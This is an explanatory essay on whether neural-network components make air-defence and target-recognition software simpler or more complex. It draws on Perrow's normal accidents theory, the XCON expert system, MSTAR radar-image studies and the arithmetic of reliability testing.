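# Whether learned components make weapon software simpler or more complex

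## Weapon software, learned components and Perrow's idea of complexity

Air-defence weapons detect aircraft and missiles by radar, identify the hostile ones and fire interceptors at them. Software does much of this work because a crew may have only minutes to respond to an aircraft and far less time for a ballistic missile. Programmers can write the software as a rule set, made up of if-then conditions and thresholds that fix in advance what the program does with each input. They can also include a learned component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data.

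Specialists disagree on whether a learned component makes a weapon simpler or more complex. Some hold that one trained function is simpler than hundreds of rules that interfere with one another. Others answer that nobody can read such a function and that testing cannot put a limit on its rare failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999) dealt with nuclear plants, ships and chemical works, treated complexity as a property of how a whole system fits together, which would make the inner workings of any one part secondary. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "complexity", which means something different in each position.

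### One radar track through the weapon

The Patriot, the US Army's long-range air-defence missile system, is a convenient example. Its basic fighting unit, the battery, has a radar, a control station for the crew, a power plant, radio masts and up to eight launchers. The radar does nearly all the sensing. *FM 44-100-2*, a US Army manual, lists surveillance, target detection, classification, identification and tracking, and interceptor tracking and guidance among the radar's functions. *Patriot Advanced Capability (PAC)-3*, from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, gives a similar list for 2018 and adds discrimination, which means picking out the warhead from the debris and decoys that fly with it.

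The radar's antenna sends out pulses and receives echoes from aircraft, but also from rain, hills and birds. The software declares a detection when an echo is stronger than some threshold. With a higher threshold, the radar gives fewer false alarms but misses more aircraft. The threshold could be replaced by a trained function that takes in the whole pattern of the returned signal and gives the probability that a real target caused it.

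A single detection gives only a point. To build a track, the software predicts where each known object should be at the next look and attaches the new echo closest to that prediction. Rules set how close an echo must be to match, how many echoes start a new track and how many missed looks end one. Mistakes at this step produce false tracks, which are objects that exist only in the computer, and DOT&E lists reducing them among the aims of the Patriot's upgrades. A trained function could match echoes to tracks.

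Classification determines whether a track represents an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the radar's signal. Rule-based software does this by comparing speed, altitude and dive angle with thresholds. A learned component suits this step well because the inputs are a few numbers, the output is one of a few labels, and recorded or simulated flights can serve as training examples.

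Identification determines who an object belongs to. The battery sends a coded radio question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply, an exchange called "identification, friend or foe". A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. The rules combine the reply with other evidence, such as whether the aircraft keeps to an agreed corridor, and the Patriot's software sorts tracks into friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. A trained function could weigh the mixed evidence, but the code check would stay a rule, because a code either matches or does not.

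The next step applies the rules of engagement, which are commanders' orders on when a battery may fire, for instance only at tracks it has identified as hostile. The software stores them as settings for which kinds of track the battery may engage and whether the crew must approve each shot. The case for a learned component is weakest here because the orders already state the rule. The launch step is mostly geometry and physics. The computer works out whether an interceptor can reach the target, from which launcher and by when, then guides it there. When several threats arrive together, rules rank them. A trained function could do the ranking or steer the interceptor.

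Each step in an air-defence weapon's software takes its input from earlier steps. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reserves "automatic" for simple threshold-based devices such as toasters and mines and "automated" for more complex rule-based ones, but he concedes that no clear boundary divides them. An air-defence weapon contains both kinds of process, from a single threshold on echo strength to the many conditions for classifying a target as "hostile".

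### How engineers train a component

A neural network is a long calculation built from small identical steps. Each step, called a unit, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and one more number, and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. Units form layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer gives a score for each possible label. The weights start out random. Engineers then feed in thousands of example tracks with known labels and use a formula, the loss, to measure how far the scores are from the right answers. The training program uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the loss, moves all the weights a little in those directions, and repeats this over the examples many times. It stops when the network does well on tracks that engineers kept out of the training set.

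Training a network produces a table of numbers, called weights, that anyone can print out but that is hard to interpret. No single weight stands for a condition such as "faster than an airliner", because the effect of each weight depends on the values of the others. Engineers can also reorder the units in a layer and get the same function from a different table. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, attributes the effectiveness of networks to "complex relationships between opaque internal parameters" and describes the methods then available for analysing what a network had learned as crude.

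A network also depends on its training examples, which stand in for the operating distribution, the situations the component will meet in use and how often each occurs. Where examples are scarce, training does little to determine the output. This leads to brittleness, the inability to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. Scharre attributes brittleness to automated systems generally, not just networks, since they cannot "step outside their programming". He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computers when they first crossed the International Date Line. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software.

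Scharre's example for neural networks is a study by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune of programs that classify images. The programs generally identified objects about as well as people do, yet they labelled pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Scharre accepts that any classifier will make some mistakes, but he worries that these are so unlike human ones that an operator can hardly predict the next one. A programmer can at least look up the value of a threshold written into conventional software.

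### Perrow's definitions

Perrow built his theory on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called interactive complexity "a characteristic of a system, not a part or an operator". He counted six kinds of component that can fail: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment. By that count, a weapon system includes its crew, its firing orders and the air traffic around it as well as its radar.

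Perrow distinguished two kinds of interaction between parts. Linear interactions follow the expected sequence of operation, or are easy to see when they do not. For example, a crane operator who sees a cable fail above a boiler knows what will happen next, although nobody planned it. Complex interactions follow sequences that nobody intended or that operators rarely encounter, and the people in charge cannot readily see or understand them.

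Perrow's tanker example is easier to understand than a reactor accident. The *Dauntless Colocotronis* was sailing up the Mississippi when it grazed a wreck that charts showed in the wrong place and deeper than it was. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread it. No designer had connected the cargo to the engines, and the crew could not have known that the slight jar they felt had created a path between them.

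Systems differ in complexity by degree. Perrow wrote that linear interactions outnumber complex ones in every system, and that even a complex system has only a few complex interactions. His term "complex" does not imply advanced technology or many parts. He classed the production of F-16 fighters as linear, though "anything but simple", and universities as complex.

An encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, contrasts eight features of complex systems with their linear opposites. The first two columns of the table below use the entry's wording. The illustrations draw on the entry, Perrow's book, Scharre and UNIDIR.

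| Complex systems | Linear systems | Illustration of the complex kind |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | Oil from a holed tank reaches the engine room close by |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | One tsunami knocks out 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | A chemical plant heats one stage with waste heat from another |
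| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | No other part, material or person can step in |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | Trading programs react to one another's trades |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single purpose, segregated controls | One control acts on several parts, or several controls act on one |
| Indirect information | Direct information | Operators infer the state of a reactor core from gauges |
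| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | Engineers learn only after a failure that lower gas pressure does not always lower a furnace's exit temperature |

The Fukushima case is also an example of a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables or misleads several parts at once.

Coupling is a separate dimension from complexity. Tight coupling means that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items", as Perrow puts it in a sentence quoted by UNIDIR. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps run in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Spare parts and safeguards are available only if a designer included them beforehand. Loosely coupled systems leave people room to improvise. A battery under missile attack is close to the tightly coupled end of the range, because the incoming missile limits the time available and classification has to happen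 before the battery fires.

A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. The encyclopedia entry gives a dam as an example of a linear, tightly coupled system, because engineers may understand a failure there and still be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take an absent one's class. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and the entry puts weapon systems in the same group. Coupling can also change. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once controllers could keep aircraft apart in narrow routes. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the two dimensions are this independent, because they think tightly coupled designs lead to interactive complexity.

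Perrow's two types of accident follow from these definitions. A component failure accident comes from one or more failed parts linked in an anticipated sequence. A system accident, which he also called a normal accident, comes from several failures that interact in a way the designers did not anticipate. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, distinguishes the two only by whether the designers foresaw the interaction. Perrow did not use "normal" to mean frequent: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

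Three Mile Island met the test. According to the encyclopedia entry, four things failed, three of which had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. In Scharre's account, the crew didn't know for eight minutes that a valve in the emergency cooling system was shut, because a repair tag hid its indicator light. They took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that a pressure-release valve had stuck open, because its indicator light had failed.

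Writers often apply the label "normal accident" more loosely than Perrow's theory allows. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, say that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. The encyclopedia entry excludes Chernobyl, along with the *Challenger* shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because it attributes each to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. Any claim that a weapon accident was "normal" in Perrow's sense must likewise rule out such mistakes as the cause.

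Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow concentrated on accidents that start from failures, although parts that work exactly as designed can also combine to cause an accident. This matters for software, which does not wear out or jam. When a program's rules produce a wrong engagement, each rule may have worked exactly as written, and the cause may be a combination of rules that nobody had considered. Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. They argue that he reached it because redundancy, which adds complexity, was the only engineering remedy he considered. Designers can also remove hazards, loosen the coupling or prepare for the consequences, as shipbuilders do when they fit lifeboats without listing every way a ship could sink.

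### Three meanings of complexity

Code complexity is the amount of program text and the number of branches in it. Programmers have more chances to make errors in longer programs. Scharre cites industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases where developers test rigorously. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rate it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors.

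Input-output complexity is the number of regions into which a function divides its inputs, treating each region differently. It depends only on what the function does, not on how the programmer wrote it, so it is the complexity a tester faces when testing the function from outside. Perrow's interactive complexity concerns the links between parts.

A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose a classifier should label a track "ballistic missile" when its speed exceeds 1,000 metres per second and its dive angle exceeds 30 degrees (both numbers are invented). A programmer can write this rule in one line of code with two conditions. On a chart with speed along the bottom and dive angle up the side, the rule creates two regions, the upper right corner and everything else, and the border between them has one bend.

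A network with two hidden units can do the same job. Let s be the speed divided by 1,000 and d the dive angle divided by 30, so that both thresholds lie at 1. The network computes

u = max(0, s)

v = max(0, s − d)

score = u − v − 1

and the program labels the track a ballistic missile when the score is above zero. A track at 1,500 metres per second in a 60-degree dive has s = 1.5 and d = 2, which gives u = 1.5, v = 0 and a score of 0.5: a missile. With the dive at 15 degrees, d falls to 0.5, v rises to 1 and the score drops to −0.5. The score always equals the smaller of s and d, minus 1, so the network agrees with the rule on every possible track. Yet it subtracts a dive angle from a speed, which no engineer would write down as a rule, and the two thresholds have merged into a single number. The input-output complexity is the same as before, while the readable conditions have gone.

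Engineers would normally train the weights instead of setting them by hand, and they would use more units. A network with 16 hidden units in one layer has 65 parameters here. Its program is still a short loop of multiplications and additions, if "max" counts as arithmetic. It has one written condition, the comparison of the score with zero, where the rule has two. But each hidden unit can draw a straight line across the chart, and 16 lines can cut it into as many as 1 + 16 + (16 × 15)/2 = 137 pieces, each with a different formula for the score. Many pieces will share a label, but the border between "missile" and "not missile" can bend wherever it crosses a line, and it may enclose an isolated region where the training set had no tracks. The network's code therefore has one condition fewer than the rule's, but its input-output complexity may be many times higher.

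Learned components can also make weapon software simpler. Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow 1,048,576 combinations. If programmers have spent years adding exceptions for particular combinations, a modest network trained on the same task may well treat its inputs more uniformly than the hand-written rules did.

Neither count determines interactive complexity. In the weapon, the two-threshold rule takes its speed from the tracker and passes its label on to identification. If the tracker briefly confuses two aircraft flying close together, the computed speed can jump and the label can change to "missile". If another rule tells the software to disregard friend-or-foe replies from missiles, which carry no transponders, a friendly aircraft then loses its protection. Each rule is easy to read, but the crew sees only a label on a screen and has seconds to doubt it. The 16-unit network could run on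 a separate training display with no connection to the launcher, and its errors would stay there.

Replacing a rule set with a learned component will usually reduce the amount of code, but its effect on the other two quantities is an open question. Input-output complexity may fall too, or it may rise inside a table of numbers where people can't find it by reading or testing. The unplanned interactions between rules may disappear, or they may reappear between the new component, the rest of the weapon and its crew. The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 and the replacement of airliners' collision-avoidance rules provide evidence on both points.

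## The view that one trained function simplifies weapon software

Supporters of replacing rule sets with learned components argue that rule sets become harder to maintain over time. Programmers begin with a few general rules and add an exception each time one fails. The exceptions start to affect one another, and eventually only a few people know the rules well enough to change one safely. A trained function maps one set of inputs to one output, and engineers correct it in one way, by adding examples and retraining it. Supporters conclude that software built around such a function has fewer places where its parts can conflict.

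The argument comes from civil software for search engines, online shops and cars. Weapon software also accumulates special cases, but there are fewer real examples to train on and its mistakes can kill people, so reasoning that holds for a search engine may not hold for a missile battery.

### Why exceptions interact

In an invented example, an air-defence program labels any track that descends faster than a certain rate as a missile. During a trial, a friendly transport aircraft makes an emergency descent and is labelled a missile. The programmers add an exception: a track that has sent a correct friendly code in the past minute is not a missile. Months later, the radar confuses two aircraft that cross, and each track ends up with the other's code. The programmers add a second exception that erases the recorded codes of any two tracks that cross. Both exceptions pass their tests. Then two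 friendly aircraft cross and one of them dives. The software has erased the code that would have protected the diving aircraft, so it labels the aircraft a missile.

This mistake takes three rules. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so for 200 rules

pairs = (200 × 199)/2 = 19,900

triples = (200 × 199 × 198)/6 = 1,313,400

A tester who checked one triple of rules a minute, day and night, would need two and a half years to check every triple in a set of 200. Adding one more rule would create another 200 pairs and 19,900 triples. Doubling the set to 400 rules would give 79,800 pairs and 10,586,800 triples, about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples.

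The number of pairs and triples in a set of rules is an upper limit on how many can interact. Two rules can interact only if one changes something the other reads, or if both set the same output. Programmers can therefore reduce the number by dividing the rules into groups that share no data. Ten separate groups of 20 rules contain 1,900 pairs and 11,400 triples in total, while 50 rules that all read and write the same data contain 19,600 triples. The count supports the argument for one trained function only where programmers cannot separate the rules. They often cannot do so in an air-defence weapon, because the rules for classification, identification and engagement all work on the same track.

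### What happened to XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose among hundreds of parts for its VAX computers. Almost every order was unique, and someone had to work out which parts were missing and where the rest should go. In 1980 the company gave this job to an expert system, a program that holds specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it under the name R1, and Digital later renamed it XCON.

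McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, reports that the prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. He then ran harder orders and showed the results to Digital's specialists. Each mistake they found led to one rule that fixed it and several more that came up in discussion. By the end of September the program had about 750 rules, so special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

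McDermott found the additions straightforward. The program applied one rule at a time, and when a general rule and a more specific one both fitted the facts, it chose the specific one. A programmer could therefore add an exception without editing the general rule, but the text of the general rule would not show where it no longer applied. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, attributed much of the trouble with large rule sets to rules whose purpose nobody had specified. They expected programs to be more predictable if engineers replaced such implicit ways of choosing between rules with explicit ones.

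Digital found XCON harder to maintain than its inventor had. Polit, who worked at the company, recalled in *R1 And Beyond* that its maintenance group needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. XCON had about 1,000 rules by then and 2,500 when Polit wrote, around 1984. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still did its job satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly difficult to change. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, report that the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital divided the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialise.

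XCON is good evidence that rule sets grow by exceptions and that large ones become hard to change, but it is weaker evidence for replacing them with a trained function. The rules changed so often largely because the products did, and a network would have needed new examples for every new part, including parts that nobody had ordered yet. Digital's remedy was a new rule language called RIME. Wright and colleagues, who built a similar program for telephone equipment at AT&T, wrote their product knowledge as declarative descriptions that software could check for contradictions before anyone used them. Neither company could have used today's kind of trained network, so their choices can't show which approach would have worked better.

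### The case for a trained function

The best-known short version of the argument is Rule 3 of *Rules of Machine Learning*, Google's guidance to its engineers. In it, Zinkevich advises choosing machine learning over a complex heuristic, or hand-written rule of thumb. He writes that a simple heuristic can get a product launched, but "a complex heuristic is unmaintainable". Engineers will have to keep updating whatever they build, and he expects a trained model to be easier to update. Yan, in *The First Rule of Machine Learning*, puts the turning point at the moment when "your 195 handcrafted rules become impossible to update without something breaking", though Yan chose the number only as an illustration.

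Zinkevich and Yan both attach conditions to this view. Zinkevich's first rule is that a team should not be afraid to launch without machine learning, because machine learning needs data and a simple heuristic may bring half the gain. Yan starts most projects without it. Zinkevich also warns that a first model brings many more infrastructure problems than its builders expect, since examples have to reach the training program correctly and the model has to receive the same inputs in use as in training. In one Google product, a table that fed a model went six months without an update. The model kept working, but slightly worse than it should have, and refreshing the table raised app installations by 2 per cent. Stale data can also go unnoticed in a rule set, but Zinkevich considers the problem more common with machine learning, because the model adjusts to the bad input.

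The trained function has one interface only if one ignores the software that prepares its data. For a weapon, that would include software to record and label flights and to convert the radar's output into the format the network expects. An engineer who changes the radar's signal processing can degrade the network's output without changing the network itself.

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, took the idea furthest in *Software 2.0* (2017), his name for programs that people produce by training a network on examples instead of writing instructions. Several of the benefits he claimed amount to simplicity. A network mostly repeats two simple operations, so engineers have only a small core to check for correctness. Each run takes the same amount of calculation and memory, so the program can't get stuck in an endless loop. A fixed amount of calculation and no endless loops would help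 a weapon that has to respond before a deadline, though Karpathy did not discuss weapons.

He also claimed that separately trained modules can "meld into an optimal whole" when engineers train them together. If engineers applied this fully to a weapon, its tracking, classification and identification steps would merge into one function, and engineers and crews would lose the intermediate results they can now check.

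Practitioners were already making such replacements. Warden (2017) wrote in *Deep Learning is Eating Software* that he saw this daily across hundreds of projects, as teams maintaining hand-written data-processing code discovered that a network could do the job. The examples he was free to name all came from Alphabet, Google's parent company, and included search ranking.

Driving is closer to the weapon problem, because a car also has to interpret sensor data and act on it within seconds. According to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, uses a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips and "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla moved the rest of the driving software from written commands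 to a network only at the end of September 2024, after city driving had moved earlier that year.

The 300,000-line figure is Tesla's own, and it measures code complexity. It does not measure how many situations the network treats differently or how hard Tesla's engineers find it to correct. The performance data do not settle these questions either. Fortune cited an independent tracker that showed city drivers covering 40 miles between critical interventions, up from 21 with the previous versions. City driving had switched to the network months before, so both numbers probably describe networks, and neither compares a network with the code it replaced.

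Critics of the argument can also draw on Karpathy's essay. He described the training examples and the network's structure as the program's source code, and wrote that most of the programming would consist of collecting, cleaning and labelling the examples. On that description, millions of video clips have replaced the 300,000 lines of code. An engineer can search the old code to find out why the program slowed at a junction, but would have to look through the clips to investigate the same behaviour in the network, and may not find the reason. Karpathy accepted this drawback, writing that in many fields people would have to choose between "a 90% accurate model we understand, or 99% accurate model we don't".

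The objection that fewer lines of code may hide as many distinctions depends on where those distinctions came from. Some come from the task. A car has to treat a red light differently from a green one whether its software consists of rules or weights, and XCON's special situations mostly reflected real parts with real constraints. Others come from the program's history, such as an exception a programmer added because an earlier one had gone wrong. Supporters have a strong point that a learned component can remove this second kind. But the trained function must still make the distinctions the task requires, or it will get those situations wrong. How much a network simplifies a weapon therefore depends on how many of its rules are old patches, which can't be judged from the amount of code deleted.

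### Recognising vehicles in radar images

Some weapons and aircraft use synthetic aperture radar to find ground vehicles. The radar combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a picture of the ground, and it works at night and through cloud. Software then identifies the vehicle in the picture, a task called automatic target recognition. This is difficult because a vehicle's radar picture changes greatly with the direction it faces and with the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down.

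One method stores templates, which are reference pictures of each vehicle from many angles. The program compares a new picture with every template for a similar angle, picks the closest match, and gives no answer if nothing matches well enough. With a template for every 10 degrees of heading at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, each vehicle type needs 36 × 4 = 144 templates, and ten types need 1,440. A tank with its turret turned, or with fuel drums on the back, may need its own set.

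A template library grows as a rule set does, but it is much tidier because the program has a single comparison rule and a long table. Adding a template can change the answer for some pictures, but only to the new template's label, and anyone can look up which template matched best. The complaint about tangled exceptions therefore applies only weakly to template libraries. The stronger complaint is that libraries always have gaps, which a network trained on the same pictures might fill by learning what a vehicle looks like in general.

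For more than 25 years researchers have tested such methods mainly on MSTAR, a public set of radar pictures of ten military vehicle types that the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. In the standard test, engineers train on pictures taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on pictures at 15 degrees. Trained networks have scored near 99 per cent on this test for several years, so the problem looks solved and the trained function looks like a success.

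Later studies found that much of this score came from the ground around the vehicles. Researchers call the echoes from the ground clutter. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided each MSTAR picture into the target, its radar shadow and the clutter, and measured how much each region contributed to the correct answer. Their measure, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. Let v be the network's score for the correct vehicle when only certain regions are visible and noise covers the others. With T for target, S for shadow and C for clutter, the contribution of the clutter is

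⅓[v(C) − v(nothing)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

The clutter's contribution is the average gain from revealing it, over every order in which the three regions could be revealed. Across eight networks, clutter made up between 27 and 50 per cent of the total contribution, and in four of them it contributed more than the vehicle. The network with the best test score, 98.2 per cent, also relied most on clutter.

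Clutter could help the networks identify vehicles because, in MSTAR, its texture and its brightness relative to the vehicle differ between vehicle types in the same way in the training and test pictures. Li and colleagues removed the brightness clue by varying the relative brightness at random. Clutter then contributed less, but the networks with the most weights still used its texture.

In a simpler experiment, reported in the single-author preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained and tested a modern network on MSTAR pictures with the vehicle hidden. A black square covered the middle 96 × 96 pixels, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still named the vehicle correctly in 73.3 per cent of cases, compared with 99.1 per cent for the full picture and 10 per cent for guessing. It reached 98.5 per cent when only the vehicle and the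 ground close to it were visible.

Shaya repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set designed to avoid MSTAR's problem, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. With the vehicle hidden, the network scored 63.3 per cent, where guessing would give 2.5 per cent. The practical effect of this appears in the official scene-change test, in which networks train on sandstone and bare soil and are tested on a factory area, city streets and woodland.

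| What the network received | Accuracy on scenes like those in training | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

On the new scenes the background misled the network, and hiding it recovered 8 of the 74 points the network had lost, so the background explains only a small part of the drop in this test. Shaya's "vehicle only" pictures may understate its effect, because they showed a square 80 pixels wide while the typical vehicle's box was 45 pixels wide, which left a lot of ground visible. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) had found earlier, in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, that networks trained on the target alone did significantly better than networks trained on target and background together. Shaya saw no such gain on the standard MSTAR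 test but a clear one when the scene changed.

Training a bigger model on more radar data does not necessarily make it rely on the vehicle rather than the background. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar pictures, and found that it relied more on the background than the ordinary network did. It scored 4 to 6 points higher than that network when the vehicle was hidden, and it reached only 16.8 per cent on new scenes. Shaya tested only one such model with one training recipe, so other large models may behave differently.

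Networks still need pictures from every angle. When Shaya trained on some depression angles and tested on others, with the same number of training pictures each time, accuracy averaged about 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. The spacing between angles therefore matters for a training set as it did for a template library. An engineer can see which entries are missing from a library by reading its table, but with a network has to check how far each new picture is from the nearest training angle.

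### What retraining changes

Supporters regard retraining as a major convenience of a learned component. Karpathy described it as fixing hard or rare cases "by including more labeled examples of those cases" instead of writing code. On this view, programmers don't have to find the right exception or worry about which other rules it will affect. Critics object that retraining adjusts shared weights, so it can change any of the function's other answers.

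The two-unit network described earlier is small enough to show this. It labels a track a ballistic missile when u − v − 1 is above zero, where u is the scaled speed s and v is the amount, if any, by which s exceeds the scaled dive angle d. A ballistic missile flying at 3,000 metres per second in a 25-degree dive has s = 3 and d = 0.83, so its score is 3 − 2.17 − 1 = −0.17 and the network misses it. Suppose the engineers add this example and retraining changes the multiplier of v from 1 to 0.9. The score rises to 3 − 1.95 − 1 = 0.05, and the network labels the missile correctly.

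The correction also lowered the dive-angle threshold at every speed above 1,000 metres per second, from 30 degrees to about 27 degrees at 2,000 metres per second, 23 at 3,000 and 17 at 5,000. The engineers had wanted a correction at only one point. A programmer with a rule set could have lowered the threshold between 2,900 and 3,100 metres per second and left every other answer unchanged, but patches of this kind lengthen rule sets and make them unmanageable. The network stays the same size, but a correction at one point also changes its answers elsewhere.

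In practice, networks have far more than two units. Li and colleagues tested networks with between 0.3 and 27.8 million weights, and even the smallest has about 45 billion pairs of weights that jointly determine the output. Supporters can reasonably reply that nobody edits weights one by one, so nobody has to check the pairs. That addresses the engineers' workload, but not which answers will change after the next round of training.

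Shaya's last experiment measured a side effect of this sort, although he trained each network from scratch instead of updating an existing one. He first trained on all 40 vehicle types at a depression angle of 15 degrees and tested at 60 degrees, where accuracy was 22.4 per cent. He then trained a network with 60-degree pictures for 30 of the types. The other ten kept the same number of training pictures, all still at 15 degrees. Accuracy on those ten fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network labelled 89.5 per cent of their pictures as one of the other 30 types. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to treat the look of a 60-degree picture as a sign that the vehicle was one of those 30. The effect was smaller with a 30-degree gap between training and test angles, where accuracy fell from 41.0 to 28.7 per cent, and slight with a 15-degree gap.

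On the 30 types with new pictures, the network scored 68.6 per cent. If all types appear equally often, overall accuracy rose from 22 to about 54 per cent, so an engineer who looked only at the average would approve the new version. In a weapon, the neglected types could include a civilian bus or an ally's new truck, and the network would usually label it as a vehicle it had pictures of. A template library could make a similar mistake, since a bus seen from 60 degrees may look more like a tank's 60-degree template than the bus's own 15-degree template. Shaya did not test templates, so the results do not show whether they would do better, but an engineer could at least find the entry that matched.

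Teams can limit the damage by rerunning every stored test after each round of training and comparing the results type by type. Zinkevich tells engineers to check a model on held-out data before they release it. This check is automatic and takes little effort, whereas programmers have no equally simple way to decide which of a million rule triples to examine. However, the check covers only recorded situations, and the main dispute about learned components in weapons is whether testing can cover the rest.

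Another remedy is to restore some written rules. A radar always records the angle at which it took a picture, so Shaya proposes that software calculate how far that angle is from the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle and pass the picture to a human analyst when the distance is large. This would be a runtime guard, which is separate, simpler software that overrides the network when a limit is crossed. Zinkevich advises adding a "policy layer" of simple rules on top of a trained model. He would also keep a proven heuristic in front of the model where one exists, so that a spam filter would block a sender it had already blacklisted without running the model. A weapon built this way would have far fewer rules than the 200 in the count above, but its engineers would still have to work out how each remaining rule interacts with the network, and repeat that work after every retraining.

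## The view that testing cannot rule out rare failures of a trained function

Critics of learned components argue that testing cannot rule out rare failures. Rerunning stored tracks after every round of training shows a team how the network labels those tracks, but a battery's crew depends on how it will label new ones. The worst mistakes, such as labelling a friendly aircraft a missile, may be so rare that no test run contains any. Critics conclude that a weapon should not depend on a function whose rare failures people cannot find by testing or reading it.

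The limit on testing follows from arithmetic and applies to any program, so critics need a further argument to show that it matters more for a trained function than for a rule set.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a classifier has a fixed probability p of mislabelling a track, and each test track is an independent random draw from the operating distribution. The probability that it labels n tracks in a row correctly is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high p. By convention, testers take as their upper limit the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

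(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a classifier mislabels fewer than one track in 100,000, a team needs 3/0.00001 = 300,000 trials without a mistake. With one mistake it needs about 474,000 trials, and with two it needs about 630,000. The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate is above the limit, fewer than one in twenty tests of 300,000 trials will finish without a mistake.

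A standard of one mislabelled aircraft per 100,000 friendly flights is not too strict. At that rate, a force whose batteries track 50,000 friendly flights in a campaign would have a 39 per cent chance of mislabelling at least one.

The trials also have to be independent. A radar looks at the same aircraft many times, and a classifier that gets it wrong on one look will probably get it wrong on the next. If 300,000 labels come from 3,000 flights, the number of independent trials may be close to 3,000, which supports only a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A test range that flew 100 different flights a day would need more than eight years to reach 300,000 flights.

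### The 1993 results on very reliable software

Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to software that must almost never fail, though neither dealt with neural networks. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* used flight control as its main case. It assumed a program that reads 10 inputs a second and must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which requires a failure rate of about 2.8 in 10^15 per input. At that rate, testing one copy of the program in real time would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

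Butler and Finelli also showed that testing can be practical for some systems, because the expected test time is proportional to how often the system receives inputs in use and how long each test takes. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, the expected time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They set such systems aside because real-time software rarely works like that.

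A track classifier in an air-defence weapon lies between these cases. If it labels 10 new tracks an hour with an error rate of one in 100,000, it fails about once in 10,000 hours, which is in the range Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. A computer that needs a tenth of a second per track can process 300,000 tracks in under nine hours, so the infeasibility result does not directly apply to this classifier. The difficulty is collecting 300,000 representative tracks and labelling each one correctly.

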